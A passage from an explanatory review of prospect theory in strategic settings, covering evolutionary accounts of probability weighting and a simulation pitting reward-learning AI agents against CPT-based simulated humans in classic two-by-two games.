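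Rieger finds a similar result for the war of attrition, in which two rivals' payoffs fall as they wait and the one who holds out longer wins a prize. Probability weighting could also have evolved without any strategic advantage. Herold and Netzer (2015) argue in *Second-best Probability Weighting* that it compensates for another bias, the S-shaped valuation of gains and losses. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017) simulates competing decision rules and also finds that the success of a risk attitude depends on how the agent weights probabilities. It concludes that risk neutrality with unbiased weighting is not evolutionarily stable on its own.

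### Simulated humans and AI agents

Waldner and colleagues simulate learning in seven two-by-two games: the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, stag hunt, battle of the sexes, Chicken, Ochs's game with prizes of 4 and 1, and a version of Crawford's game. They pair three types of agent in every combination:

- The **AI** learns the average reward from each action by trial and error and usually picks the highest.
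- The **learning human** also learns rewards by trial and error, but chooses between actions by their CPT values, using the 1992 parameters.
- The **aware human** knows the payoffs. For each of its own actions, it works out the opponent's best reply, then chooses the action with the best result.

The reference point is either a moving average of the agent's own past payoffs, a moving average of the opponent's payoffs, or the payoff the agent expects given its beliefs. Each simulation lasts 50,000 steps, and agents either ignore the past or remember the last two rounds.

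In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, nearly all pairs settled on mutual defection. Among players without memory, the main exception was a learning human who cooperated about 10% of the time against an aware human. The learning human's reference point followed its opponent's payoffs. Waldner and colleagues could not explain this cooperation, and prospect theory does not predict it, because CPT players never choose an action that another single action dominates.

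Some of the mixing may come from a rule for near-ties. When the values of two actions differ by less than 0.1, the agent chooses almost at random, taking the better action at most 52% of the time. Diminishing sensitivity makes near-ties more likely when payoffs lie far from the reference point, because it shrinks the differences in their values. In the battle of the sexes without memory, learning humans sometimes chose their opponent's preferred event 90% of the time and an action that earned them almost nothing the other 10%. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, but a player who knew the opponent's choice would still strictly prefer to match it.

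The aware human's results come more from its decision rule than from prospect theory. It reasons as if it moved first and the opponent then replied. In Chicken it goes straight, expecting the other driver to swerve, so two aware humans crash every time and lose 10 each. In the battle of the sexes, two aware humans choose different events and earn nothing. In stag hunt, where hunting the stag together pays most but hunting it alone pays nothing, the same reasoning leads both to cooperate. An agent that used this rule to maximise average money would make the same choices in all three games. Neither the crash in Chicken nor the failure to coordinate in the battle of the sexes is a Nash equilibrium.

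The AI had no consistent advantage. Without memory, pairs of AIs settled on the worse equilibrium of stag hunt, while most other pairs found the better one. In matching pennies with memory, some learning humans chose one side 90% of the time, yet rewards stayed nearly equal. Favoring one side does not lower a player's expected reward against an opponent who plays each side half the time, so equal rewards are not evidence that the players had reached an equilibrium.

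Ochs's game is the only one where the simulations can be compared with human play. Among agents without memory, Ann showed heads about half the time in most pairings, and Bo's frequency of heads clustered near 50% or near 10%. The lower cluster is close to the 12% that CPT predicts. The cluster at 50% includes the pairs of simulated aware humans, for whom heads and tails always tie because each expects to lose either way. Ochs's human subjects showed heads 35% of the time in Bo's role, which is not near either cluster.
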